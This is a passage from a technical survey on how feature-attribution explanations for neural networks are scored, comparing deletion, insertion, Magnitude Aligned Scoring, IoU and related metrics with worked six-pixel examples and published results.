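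Walker and colleagues regard this as the right result because the two maps look alike apart from the noise. They judge this by eye and don't check whether the network ignores the noisy pixels. The winning method, guided backpropagation, also produces sharp maps that are a poor guide to how a network reached its decision, because they depend little on its later layers. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights in those layers with random ones, and the maps barely changed.

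A saturated probability can make MAS rank a distorted attribution above the exact one. Suppose again that the six-pixel image has a rival label whose score stays at 0. Restoring A alone raises the rescaled probability to 0.96, although A accounts for 0.4 of the logit. The exact contributions get a MAS insertion score of 0.83. Cubing them moves more of the total onto A and raises the score to 0.92. Using the logit as the response avoids this.

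### Tests of offset, consistency and replacement

Walker and colleagues tested MAS with a ResNet-101 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs. In one test, they added a constant equal to 5 to 50% of each map's largest value to the maps of three methods for 1,000 images from each collection. They measured how far the average score curve moved relative to the area under the original curve. The MAS curves moved by 20 to 28%, while the curves for insertion, deletion and two related insertion scores moved by exactly 0, as they must.

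MAS therefore responds to an offset, but an offset does not always worsen the score. Squaring the exact contributions of the six pixels gives (16, 9, 4, 1, 0, 0), and this map has a MAS deletion score of 0.389. Adding 2 to every value improves the score to 0.375, because the squared map was too concentrated and the constant spreads it out. When Walker and colleagues added noise instead of a constant, the advantage of MAS was less consistent. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the MAS insertion curve moved by 14.65% and the plain insertion curve by 14.17%.

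Their consistency test asked whether a score ranks three methods in the same order on each of 5,000 images. They report Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance:

| Images and network | Deletion | MAS deletion | Insertion | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 0.378 | 0.678 | 0.479 | 0.634 |
| ImageNet, transformer | 0.330 | 0.669 | 0.128 | 0.491 |
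| RESISC45, ResNet-101 | 0.181 | 0.497 | 0.015 | 0.158 |
| RESISC45, transformer | 0.117 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.259 |

MAS is more consistent in every row, but that doesn't show that its rankings are correct. Counting the pixels with attributions close to zero would also rank a sharp method above a noisy one on nearly every image, without running the model. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the consistent order was guided backpropagation first, integrated gradients in the middle and the plain gradient last.

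MAS also had the higher agreement in all 24 comparisons between rankings made with the usual replacement values and rankings made with random colours or the dataset mean. For deletion on ImageNet with ResNet-101, the rank correlation for MAS was 0.680 with either new replacement, compared with 0.369 and 0.368 for plain deletion. Some of this stability is automatic, because $D_k$ is computed from the attribution alone and doesn't depend on the replacement value.

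### Attributions optimised for these scores

Since 2025, researchers have also used such scores to produce attributions. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, build an attribution, MDA, in two stages:

1. Starting from a blurred picture, restore whichever patch raises the class probability most, and continue until the probability reaches 90% of its original value. Order the remaining patches with a similar search that starts from a black picture and adds the least useful patch each time.
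2. Average the insertion curve with one minus the deletion curve. Find the closest curve whose steps never get larger, and give each patch a value based on its step.

The second stage makes the density response follow the model response as closely as the order allows. The table compares MDA with three existing methods on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Transformer Input Sampling (TIS) scores patches by hiding sets of them inside the network, and bidirectional attention combines attention weights with gradients. The third, AHA, comes from *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026), which used the same pictures. Both columns give insertion minus deletion.

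| Method | Order only | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.471 |
| MDA | 0.624 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.230 |
| Bidirectional attention | 0.542 | 0.329 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.496 | 0.311 |

MDA does best on the score it optimises, but on plain deletion, where lower is better, it scores 0.232 and TIS scores 0.196. MDA's search gives priority to insertion, and different orders score well on the two tests. In a trial on 100 pictures, a version tuned only for insertion scored 0.875 on MAS insertion and a poor 0.649 on MAS deletion. A version tuned only for deletion scored 0.581 on MAS insertion and 0.216 on MAS deletion.

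Walker and colleagues acknowledge in this later paper that MAS encourages sparse attributions, which mark only the minimum a model needs. They therefore offer a denser version that covers everything relevant. On the same trial pictures, its MAS difference was 0.235, about half the sparse version's 0.472. As an independent check, they also compared MDA with object outlines. It had the best IoU, but they had chosen the density setting that did best on the same test.

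Schinagl and colleagues train a separate network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores. The trained network takes 0.016 seconds per picture, compared with 13.6 for MDA. Sorting provides no useful gradient, so they instead softly assign picture regions to evenly spaced ranks. Regions with nearly equal values get blurred masks, which perturb the whole picture weakly and score badly. The training therefore pushes values apart, even though the original scores ignore size. Nothing in the training makes the values proportional to the regions' effects, yet AHA comes close to MDA on MAS. This is more evidence that a high MAS score doesn't require correct sizes.

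MAS is also used as a second score alongside insertion and deletion. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test VTRACE, which attributes a vision-language model's written response to image patches and words of the prompt. On questions the model answered correctly, VTRACE scored 0.171 on deletion, compared with 0.209 for the best rival. Its lead was wider on MAS deletion, at 0.235 compared with 0.338.

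VTRACE sets the relative size of image and text attributions by measuring the model's response. Let $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ be the fall in the response's log-probability when Yuan and colleagues hide the image, the text or both. The image's Shapley value is

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T),$$

and the text's has the same form. They multiply every image attribution by one factor so that the two totals have the ratio $\phi_I : \phi_T$. This can't change the order among the patches, but it moves patches relative to words. On the joint ranking it improved plain deletion from 0.200 to 0.187. The check covers only the two totals, so the sizes within the image remain untested.

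### Soft removal of words

For text, DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER benchmark has two tests that remove whole words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted label's probability after removing the words with the highest attributions, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone preserve that probability. Two attributions that pick the same top words get the same scores, whatever values they assign to them. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replace this all-or-nothing removal with a gradual one. The model represents each word as a vector of numbers, and soft sufficiency keeps each number with probability $a_i$, the word's attribution on a scale from 0 to 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft comprehensiveness does the same with probability $1 - a_i$.

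They judged the scores by how often each one rated a real attribution above random numbers for the same text. Across five attribution methods and four tasks, the rate rose from 0.394 with the old comprehensiveness score to 0.529 with the soft one, and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. A coin toss would get 0.5, so both soft scores were still close to chance. Ties may explain some of the low rates, since the formulas set negative changes to zero and a tie counts as a failure.

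The soft scores are also biased towards large attributions. The larger a word's attribution, the more of the word the sufficiency test keeps and the comprehensiveness test removes. If we treat the six pixels as words and divide each attribution map by its largest entry, the two soft scores are equal in this additive model, and a map that gives every word a 1 gets the maximum score on both.

| Attribution | Average share kept | Soft score | Soft score with half kept |
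|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| "Swapped" | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| "Offset" | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| "Object" | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this bias when testing attributions for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on film review classification. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, kept 62 words and came first of eight on soft sufficiency. Random attributions kept 80 words on average and came second. The other six, all established methods, kept 8 to 21 words and scored lower.

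Their correction raises every attribution to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each map so that the average share kept equals a fixed target $\pi$. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The last column of the table applies the correction with a target of one half, and "offset" now scores lower than the exact attribution. "Swapped" still scores slightly higher than the exact attribution, because when the amount to keep is fixed, the best strategy is to keep all of the top three words and nothing else. The corrected score rewards choosing the right words but doesn't require attributions proportional to the words' effects.

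With the correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models that Huang and Chan tested. But on comprehensiveness, at least two established methods still scored below random on each model. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on sufficiency. In the sufficiency curves for one sentiment dataset, most methods beat random attributions only when the test kept at least half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

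## When the choice of score changes the winner

Each of the three made-up attributions for the six-pixel image now has a deletion area, an IoU and an MSE. The deletion area is computed by replacing pixels with black, the IoU compares the attribution's top three pixels with the hand-drawn mask of B, C and E, and the MSE compares its values with the exact contributions.

| Attribution | Deletion area (lower is better) | IoU (higher is better) | MSE (lower is better) |
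|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Offset" | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| "Swapped" | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| "Object" | 0.383 | 1.0 | 2.54 |

Excluding the exact attribution, "offset" wins on deletion, "object" wins on IoU and "swapped" wins on MSE. Each winner has an error that its score doesn't measure. "Offset" overstates every pixel by 2, but deletion uses only the order. "Object" credits pixel E, which has no effect on the output, but IoU doesn't use the model. "Swapped" ranks B above A, but MSE depends only on how far each value is from the truth. Moving 0.6 from B to A, instead of from A to B, would give (4.6, 2.4, 2, 1, 0, 0), which has the same MSE of 0.12 and the correct order.

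The winner by average rank depends on which scores are included. Over the three scores, "swapped" has the best average rank (1.83), followed by "object" (2) and "offset" (2.17). Adding the share of mass in the mask as a fourth score puts "object" first (1.75) and "swapped" second (1.88). The fourth score measures nearly the same thing as IoU, so adding it mostly counts overlap twice.

If the model is additive and the test uses the replacement value that the attribution was measured from, the exact contributions have an MSE of zero and the smallest possible deletion area. An inexact attribution can also have the smallest deletion area, as "offset" does with an MSE of 4. IoU agrees with the other two scores on the exact attribution only if the mask contains the pixels with the largest contributions. If the annotator had marked A, B and C, the exact attribution, "offset" and "swapped" would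 all have an IoU of 1, and "object" would have 0.5.

### An exact reference that loses the deletion test

When features interact, exact Shapley values can score worse on deletion than another ranking. Suppose a model has three features, and its output is 3 if A and B are both present, plus 2 if C is present. A and B share the 3 equally, so the Shapley values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Deletion therefore removes C first, which gives outputs of 5, 3, 0, 0 and an area under the curve of 5.5. Removing A first, then C, gives 5, 2, 0, 0 and an area of 4.5, which is a better score because smaller areas are better.

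The attribution (3, 0, 2), which gives the whole interaction to A, produces the better order. Its MSE against the Shapley values is 1.5. An attribution that gives A and B equal values puts C either before both or after both, so it can't match this order unless all three values tie and the tie-break happens to put C in the middle. Equal treatment of interchangeable features is one of the conditions that define the Shapley value, so here the deletion test gives a better score to an attribution that violates that condition.

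Insertion gives the opposite result:

| Order | An attribution with this order | Deletion area | Insertion area | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| A, B, C | Occlusion (3, 3, 2) | 6.5 | 5.5 | −1 |
| A, C, B | (3, 0, 2) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The order that scores best on deletion scores worst on insertion, where a larger area under the curve is better. The Shapley order scores best on insertion and on the difference between the two scores.

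The win on the difference is not a coincidence. Suppose a model's output is a sum of terms that each need one feature, or two features together, to be present. A feature's Shapley value is then its own term plus half of every pair term it belongs to. Let $T$ be the top $k$ features and $R$ the rest. Insertion records $f(x_T)$ after $k$ steps, and deletion records $f(x_R)$. A pair with one member in $T$ and the other in $R$ adds nothing to either output, and it adds equal halves to the two sums of Shapley values, so

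$$f(x_T) - f(x_R) = \sum_{i \in T}\phi_i - \sum_{i \in R}\phi_i.$$

Sorting by Shapley value makes the right side as large as possible at every $k$. So for such a model, no attribution scores higher than the exact Shapley attribution on insertion minus deletion, if both tests use the same replacement value as the Shapley calculation.

This guarantee no longer holds when three features interact. For example, if the output is 3 when A, B and C are all present, plus 1.2 when D is present, the Shapley values are 1, 1, 1 and 1.2. This ranks D first, and insertion minus deletion is 0.6. Ranking D second raises the difference to 1.2. Deep networks can have interactions among any number of features, so an exact attribution could score worse than another ranking on either test or on their difference.

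### Three winners on one vision transformer

The best method also depends on the score when the networks are trained. *Playing the Network Backward* describes attribution as a game in which two players trace paths from a network's output back to its input. It uses this game to derive RG ("routing game"), a method that extends layer-wise relevance propagation. The table shows nine methods on the transformer ViT-B/16, tested on 565 pictures with pixel-level object masks. The last column is the area under the first 20% of the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better.

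| Method | Share of mass in mask | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RG | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 |
| RG, averaged over altered copies | 0.698 | 0.855 | 7.80 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 |
| TIBAV | 0.615 | 0.878 | 7.60 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 |
| GAE | 0.533 | 0.743 | 7.62 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 |
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 |

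RG has the largest share of attribution mass inside the annotated region, but KernelSHAP scores best on the pointing game and AttnLRP scores best on pixel flipping. AttnLRP and LRP-γ are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and GAE combines attention weights with gradients.

The split between RG and AttnLRP is unlikely to be due to chance, because their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap on either score. For share of mass, the intervals are 0.692 to 0.730 for RG and 0.628 to 0.660 for AttnLRP. For pixel flipping, they are 7.31 to 7.64 for RG and 6.23 to 6.62 for AttnLRP. The pattern also recurs on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and on a second image dataset, Pascal VOC. In each case, a version of RG has the highest share of mass and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation does best on pixel flipping.

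KernelSHAP wins the pointing game because of how the test handles ties. KernelSHAP gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, so all the pixels in the top superpixel tie for first place, and the test counts a hit if any of them lies inside the mask. When the test instead picks one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP scores below the averaged version of RG.

All three scores rank the plain gradient last, but they agree on little else. Kendall's τ measures how similar two rankings are. It is the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. For the nine methods in the table, τ is between 0.20 and 0.25 for every pair of scores. Without the gradient, all three values are within 0.04 of zero, though eight methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The share of mass and the pointing game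 both use the object mask, yet their rankings are no closer to each other than either is to the pixel-flipping ranking.

The choice of score can also determine which version of a method enters the comparison. *Playing the Network Backward* tried 2,021 configurations across all the methods on separate pictures, and the table shows each tunable method with the settings that localised best. In RG, a low temperature setting concentrates the attribution on the strongest paths through the network. With the other settings near their selected values, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of mass from 0.461 to 0.723.

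The settings selected for localisation made pixel flipping worse. The standard form of RG has a share of mass of 0.509 and a pixel-flipping area of 6.97, and these settings raised the area to 7.48. Settings selected for faithfulness scores lowered it to 6.78, which is still behind AttnLRP's 6.43. A table that reports only one of these versions does not show the trade-off. The paper notes that sharper routing can remove evidence that the network uses but that lies outside the mask.

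### Near the top on deletion, last on IoU

Myana and colleagues report both kinds of score for six networks. IDGI, the method that weights pixels by their squared gradients, is first or second on deletion for all six and last on IoU for all six. SmoothGrad is last on insertion for all six but second on IoU for five. Their results for MobileNetV4, a small convolutional network, show both patterns:

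| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | IoU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.363 | 0.412 | 0.162 |
| IDGI | 0.364 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.457 | 0.179 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.467 | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.560 | 0.077 | 0.136 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.563 | 0.356 | 0.050 |

Guided integrated gradients ranks second on insertion and last on deletion, so the two tests conflict in a real network as well as in the three-feature model. If a comparison reported only one of them, readers' impression of the method would depend heavily on which one it was.

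Across the six networks, Kendall's τ between the deletion and IoU rankings ranges from −0.07 to 0.20. IDGI causes much of the disagreement, and without it τ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Its low IoU may come more from the fixed thresholds, which penalise peaked maps, than from where it puts its attribution. Part of the apparent conflict between faithfulness and localisation could therefore come from how the two scores treat the sizes of attribution values.

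Of the six methods, ERIG, the paper's own, is first on IoU and first or second on deletion and insertion for every network. But the size of its lead depends heavily on the type of score. Myana and colleagues report an average lead of 0.44% on the rank-based scores and about 28% on the localisation scores. They say this is because ranking can't capture the properties in which ERIG improves most.

The 28% also depends heavily on one network, DeiT3. ERIG's lead in IoU over the next-best method is 151% there, where most of the other methods score below 0.03, but averages 17% on the other five networks. On ViT-Base the lead is 5%, and SmoothGrad beats ERIG on pixel accuracy, the share of pixels that a thresholded map correctly labels as object or background.

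### Scores of order against scores of size

On ViT-B/16, AHA, the network trained on deletion and insertion, beat MDA on those scores but lost to it on Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). Schinagl and colleagues also tested both methods on ViT-B/32, a transformer with larger patches, and reported IoU there as well. The first column of scores covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. The next two columns cover only correctly classified images.

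| Method | Insertion minus deletion, all pictures | Insertion minus deletion, correct pictures | MAS, correct pictures | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.418 | 0.723 | 0.589 | 0.667 |
| MDA | 0.397 | 0.708 | 0.616 | 0.702 |
| TIS | 0.439 | not reported | not reported | 0.586 |
| ViT-CX | 0.362 | not reported | not reported | 0.535 |

AHA beats MDA on order but loses to it on MAS and IoU. ViT-CX, which scores patches by their effect on the output, ranks last wherever all four methods have a result.

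TIS leads the first column but is third on IoU. On ViT-B/16, it also leads when the test uses all 50,000 images, scoring 0.496 against 0.473 for AHA and 0.456 for MDA, but it is well behind both in the 5,000-image comparison. That comparison follows MDA's own protocol, which picks five high-confidence images per class and uses a blur for insertion and black for deletion.

The different replacements explain at most part of the change, because TIS still leads AHA, 0.568 to 0.547, when the blurred insertion score is combined with the black deletion score for all 50,000 pictures. The selection of pictures, or the way the protocol adapts the blur to each picture, must account for some of it. Two reasonable protocols can therefore produce different winners on the same score.

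Two scores that use the sizes of the attribution values can also disagree with each other. The average drop percentage measures how far the model's confidence falls when each pixel of the picture is multiplied by its attribution, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A smaller drop is better. A map that gives every pixel a 1 leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score, so this measure favours dense maps, whereas MAS favours sparse ones. On ViT-B/16, MDA has the best MAS of the methods tested, but its average drop of 48.7% puts it eighth of nine. TIS has the smallest drop, at 11.2%. ViT-CX has the next smallest, at 12.5%, although it is only seventh on insertion minus deletion.

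With AHA, the order of the attributions can improve while their sizes get worse. Schinagl and colleagues took the AHA network trained for ViT-B/32, applied it to ViT-B/16 and adjusted it for each picture with three training steps on the deletion and insertion scores. Its insertion minus deletion was then 0.739, higher than the 0.715 of the unadjusted network trained for ViT-B/16, but its MAS was lower, at 0.427 compared with 0.471. The three steps optimise the order, so there was no reason to expect the sizes to improve too.

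Some scores agree because they are almost the same measurement. Schinagl and colleagues also removed regions in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and tracked the model's accuracy instead of its confidence. The difference between those two curves ranks nine methods in the same order as insertion minus deletion, on both transformers. Both scores depend on how the network reacts to similar altered pictures, so their agreement adds little independent evidence for the ranking. In *AttributionLab*, F1 and the modified insertion and deletion tests agreed for a similar reason, since all of them counted white pixels.

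### Measured correlations between scores

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, tested how far 14 scores agree by computing them all for the same nine attribution methods and three dummy maps that ignore the model. They averaged each score over 2,000 ImageNet pictures for two networks and over 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for one, then computed Kendall's τ for each pair of scores across the 12 maps. None of the scores uses a mask, so the study can't show how deletion relates to IoU.

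The scores fall into four groups, and no score had a significant correlation with one from another group on either of the ImageNet networks:

- Faithfulness, which includes pixel flipping.
- Robustness, or how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly.
- Complexity, or how concentrated an attribution is.
- Randomisation, or how much an attribution changes when the network's weights or the label to be explained change.

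Within groups, some scores were nearly redundant with each other. Stassin and colleagues treat a τ above 0.9 as a sign of redundancy, meaning that two scores order at least 95% of pairs the same way. The largest change and the average change under small alterations had a τ of 0.91 on one ImageNet network and 1.0 on the other. For two measures of concentration, τ was 0.97 and 1.0.

The faithfulness scores agreed least, although they are all supposed to measure the same property. No pair was significantly correlated on every network and dataset. Scores agreed best when they used the attribution in similar ways. The two that agreed most on ImageNet, with a τ of 0.82 on ResNet-50 and 0.73 on VGG-16, both correlate attribution sizes with drops in output, one for sets of pixels and the other for individual features. Pixel flipping and selectivity, which removes whole patches in order of attribution,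 had a τ of 0.79 on CIFAR-10.

These correlations also change with the value that replaces the removed pixels. Between pixel flipping and a score called monotonicity, τ was −0.67 when the replacement was white and −0.01 when it was drawn at random between the picture's lowest and highest values. With 12 maps there are 66 pairs, so a τ of −0.67 means that the two scores rank about 55 of the pairs in opposite orders.

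The negative sign needs careful interpretation. Low pixel-flipping area and high monotonicity are both good, so correlating the raw numbers would turn agreement into a negative τ. Stassin and colleagues seem to have aligned the scores' directions first, because their two measures of concentration have a positive τ even though one rises as the other falls. If so, the two faithfulness scores mostly contradict each other when the replacement is white and are unrelated when it is random values. If they used the raw numbers, the two scores mostly agree when the replacement is white. Either way, a strong relationship disappears when only the replacement changes.

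The monotonicity test restores features from the lowest attribution to the highest and, in this study, records the share of steps at which the class probability rises. Like pixel flipping, it uses only the order of the attributions, so their sizes can't explain the disagreement. In the six-pixel model, whatever the order, restoring A, B, C or D raises the output and restoring E or F doesn't. If the test records the raw output, every attribution in the example therefore gets the same score. Scores can differ only when features interact, when some features count against the label, or when the altered picture makes the network behave erratically. The ranking then depends only on those effects, and the erratic behavior varies with the values that replace the removed features.

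Even the same score can rank methods differently when the replacement changes. When Stassin and colleagues compared each score under two replacements, τ always stayed above 0.85 for selectivity but sometimes fell below 0.2 for pixel flipping and monotonicity. Picard and colleagues found the same instability in deletion rankings, with more methods and replacements. Changing the replacement can therefore alter a pixel-flipping ranking about as much as changing the score.

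Each coefficient is uncertain because it is based on only 12 maps, three of them dummies. Even unrelated rankings of 12 items reach a τ of about ±0.45 in 5% of cases, and the study compares many pairs, though it corrects its significance tests for the number of comparisons. The study also averages over 2,000 pictures before ranking, so the coefficients describe whole methods. Two scores that agree about methods could still disagree about individual pictures.

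### When cost decides the score

Researchers can't always choose the score that matches their claim. Computing an exact Shapley reference takes 4,096 model runs per input for a table with 12 columns, but about $10^{59}$ for a picture cut into 196 patches. Squared error is therefore an easy way to judge a Shapley estimator on a small table, but insertion and deletion are often the only practical scores on pictures, so the same estimator may be judged by two quite different tests.

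SimSHAP shows what can get lost between them. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation*, designed it for both tables and images. It trains a network to output all the Shapley values of an input in a single pass, using cheap and noisy estimates as training targets. For an input with $d$ features, it draws a subset $S$, runs the model on it, and sets the target for feature $i$ to

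$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{f(x)-f(x')}{d} + \begin{cases}\gamma\,(d-|S|)\,f(x_S) & \text{if } i \in S\\ -\gamma\,|S|\,f(x_S) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

or to the average of this over several subsets. Here $\gamma$ is a constant that depends only on $d$. The method draws very small and very large subsets more often than medium ones, in proportions that make the average target equal to the Shapley value.

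A single target can be far from that average. In the six-pixel image, where $\gamma$ is 0.761, drawing pixel A alone gives a model output of 4 and a target of 0.761 × 5 × 4 + 10/6 = 16.9 for A and −1.4 for each other pixel. The exact contributions are (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0). Training minimises the squared distance to many such targets, which pushes the network's output towards their average. The training loss can't measure accuracy, because it would stay high even if the network's output were perfect.

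Each target adds up to 10, the correct change in output, but the trained network's attributions may not. FastSHAP, an earlier method of the same kind, can correct its output by adding the same amount to every feature so that the total is right. Zhang, Tian and colleagues omit this step because their targets are already correct on average.

If a method leaves out a step that adds the same amount to every feature's attribution, squared error on a small table would show whether the omission does any harm. On an image, insertion and deletion scores can't show this, because they depend only on the order of the pixels' attributions, which the step doesn't change. They would also miss a network that shrank all its attributions towards their mean, since that preserves the order too. A good insertion score on images is therefore no evidence that the accuracy measured on tables carries over.

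Liu and colleagues cut each picture into a few large patches, which makes an exact reference practical to compute but tests much coarser attributions than most people would want to look at. A long sampling run keeps the detail, but it takes so much computation that it is hard to do for a large network and thousands of photographs.

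## Testing the score itself

When two scores rank different attribution methods first, they may measure different properties, or one may not measure anything useful. Before relying on a score's ranking, researchers can test the score by comparing its rankings across images and by applying it to deliberately damaged explanations and to maps that explain nothing.

### Consistency from image to image

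In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues borrowed reliability measures from psychological testing to check scores for attribution maps. They found that scores changed greatly with details such as whether zero or noise replaced the removed pixels, and that the resulting rankings of methods could be unreliable. The approach treats each image as a judge who ranks the same methods. Krippendorff's alpha, which Walker and colleagues used to test Magnitude Aligned Scoring, measures how far such judges agree (1 is perfect agreement):

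$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ measures how much the images' rankings actually differ, and $D_e$ how much they would differ if each image ranked the methods at random. For rankings without ties, the calculation is:

1. Score every method on every image, and rank the methods separately for each image.
2. For each method and each pair of images, square the difference between the method's two ranks. The average is $D_o$.
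3. Pool all the ranks from all the images and average the squared difference over every pair in the pool. This gives $D_e$.

Suppose a score ranks the methods "offset" first, "swapped" second and "object" third on two images, and reverses the top two on a third image. The nine ranks are three 1s, three 2s and three 3s, and the average squared difference over all 36 pairs is 54/36 = 1.5. Nine of those pairs compare the same method's ranks on two images. The third image differs from each of the others by one rank on two methods, so four of these nine squared differences are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives an average of 4/9 = 0.44. Alpha is 1 − 0.44/1.5 = 0.70. If the score had reversed the whole ranking on the third image, alpha would have been −0.19.

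With $N$ images and $m$ methods, this calculation simplifies to

$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\bar\rho)\left(1 - \frac{1}{Nm}\right),$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from two images. With hundreds of images, alpha is practically the same as $\bar\rho$.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) computed alpha for many scores, using 256 correctly classified images from each of eight collections. The collections ranged from 28 by 28 pixel handwritten digits to 224 by 224 pixel photographs. Most scores had low alphas, and insertion was among the least consistent on nearly every collection. Alphas were generally highest on the two collections with the smallest images. No score for the accuracy of attributions was the most consistent on all eight.

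The average ranking can be repeatable even when alpha is low. If the rankings from two images correlate at only 0.1 on average, the average ranks from two separate sets of 256 images should correlate at about 0.97. The score would still be a poor way to choose a method for a single image.

Gevaert and colleagues also found low correlations between most pairs of scores, which suggests that the scores measure different properties. Versions of the same score with different replacement values correlated much more strongly. For deletion on ImageNet, the correlation between the mean-colour and blur versions was 0.87. They conclude that running many replacements is mostly redundant.

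That conclusion seems to contradict Picard and colleagues, who found that the replacement changes the ranking of methods. However, Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images for each method, then averaged the correlations over the methods. They recorded logits and removed at most 15% of the pixels, so an image with a large initial logit tends to have a large deletion area whichever replacement is used. Two replacements can therefore agree about which images have large areas but disagree about which method is best. The average correlation of 0.87 is not a good reason to compare methods with only one replacement.

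Their guidelines for choosing an attribution method have six steps:

1. Choose a baseline that any real method should beat, such as a random map or an edge detector.
2. Choose the scores, either by judgement or with a small pilot. Their ImageNet example used 64 images, dropped scores with an alpha below 0.3 and removed redundant ones.
3. Discard methods whose maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised.
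4. Score the remaining methods on a larger set of images.
5. Test each method against the baseline, correcting for the number of tests.
6. Compare the best few methods in pairs, and report the share of images on which each one wins.

The 2024 study uses paired t-tests for the last two steps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, a 2022 preprint by Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests because the scores may not follow a normal distribution. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between two methods by size, then compares the rank totals of the positive and negative differences. If one method leads by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on four images and trails by 0.1 on a fifth, the totals are 14 and 1. A result at least this lopsided would occur by chance with probability 0.125, so five images are too few to conclude that the first method scores better.

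The share of images on which one method does better than another can differ greatly between datasets. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images, did better than plain DeepLIFT on 60 to 80% of ImageNet images by most scores. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images, although it needs much less computation than DeepSHAP.

Selecting scores for high alpha is risky, because a score that ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. On the large photographs, the most consistent score of attribution accuracy was Impact Coverage, which pastes in a patch designed to change the network's prediction and computes the IoU between the patch and the pixels with the highest attributions. It assumes that every part of the patch matters equally. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that this favours coarse maps, since a precise map might highlight only the few pixels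 that changed the prediction. Such a bias can raise alpha by favouring the same methods on every image. A preference for sharp maps may raise the alpha of Magnitude Aligned Scoring in the same way.

### Damaging an explanation on purpose

A damage test starts with an explanation that is known to be good, makes it worse in a controlled way and checks whether the score gets worse too. For the six-pixel image, the starting point can be the exact contributions:

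| Damage | Attribution | Deletion area | IoU | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add 2 to every pixel | (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
| Reverse the first four values | (1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 0) | 0.417 | 0.5 | 3.33 |
| Exchange A and E | (0, 3, 2, 1, 4, 0) | 0.517 | 1.0 | 5.33 |

MSE gets worse in every case. Deletion, with ties broken alphabetically, detects every kind of damage except the constant. IoU fails to detect two kinds of damage and improves with the third, because moving the credit from A to E makes the top three pixels match the hand-drawn mask.

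Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, carried out a damage test on trained models for tabular data, along with a new score of their own. The score measures how well an explanation can reproduce the model's predictions. It needs a curve for each feature showing how the feature's value affects the output. Two of the methods they tested produce such curves directly:

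- A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets the feature to each value in turn and averages the model's predictions over the data.
- Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in the feature, using only data points with nearby values.

SHAP and LIME produce separate numbers for each row of data. To turn these into curves, Selbæk and Hammer divide the rows into 20 bins by the feature's value and average the attributions in each bin. For a new row $x$, they then read each curve $c_j$ at that row's value and add the results:

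$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant $\alpha_0$ is adjusted to the data. The score is the $R^2$ between $g$ and the model's predictions on rows that weren't used to build the explanation. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for doing no better than the model's average prediction, and negative for doing worse.

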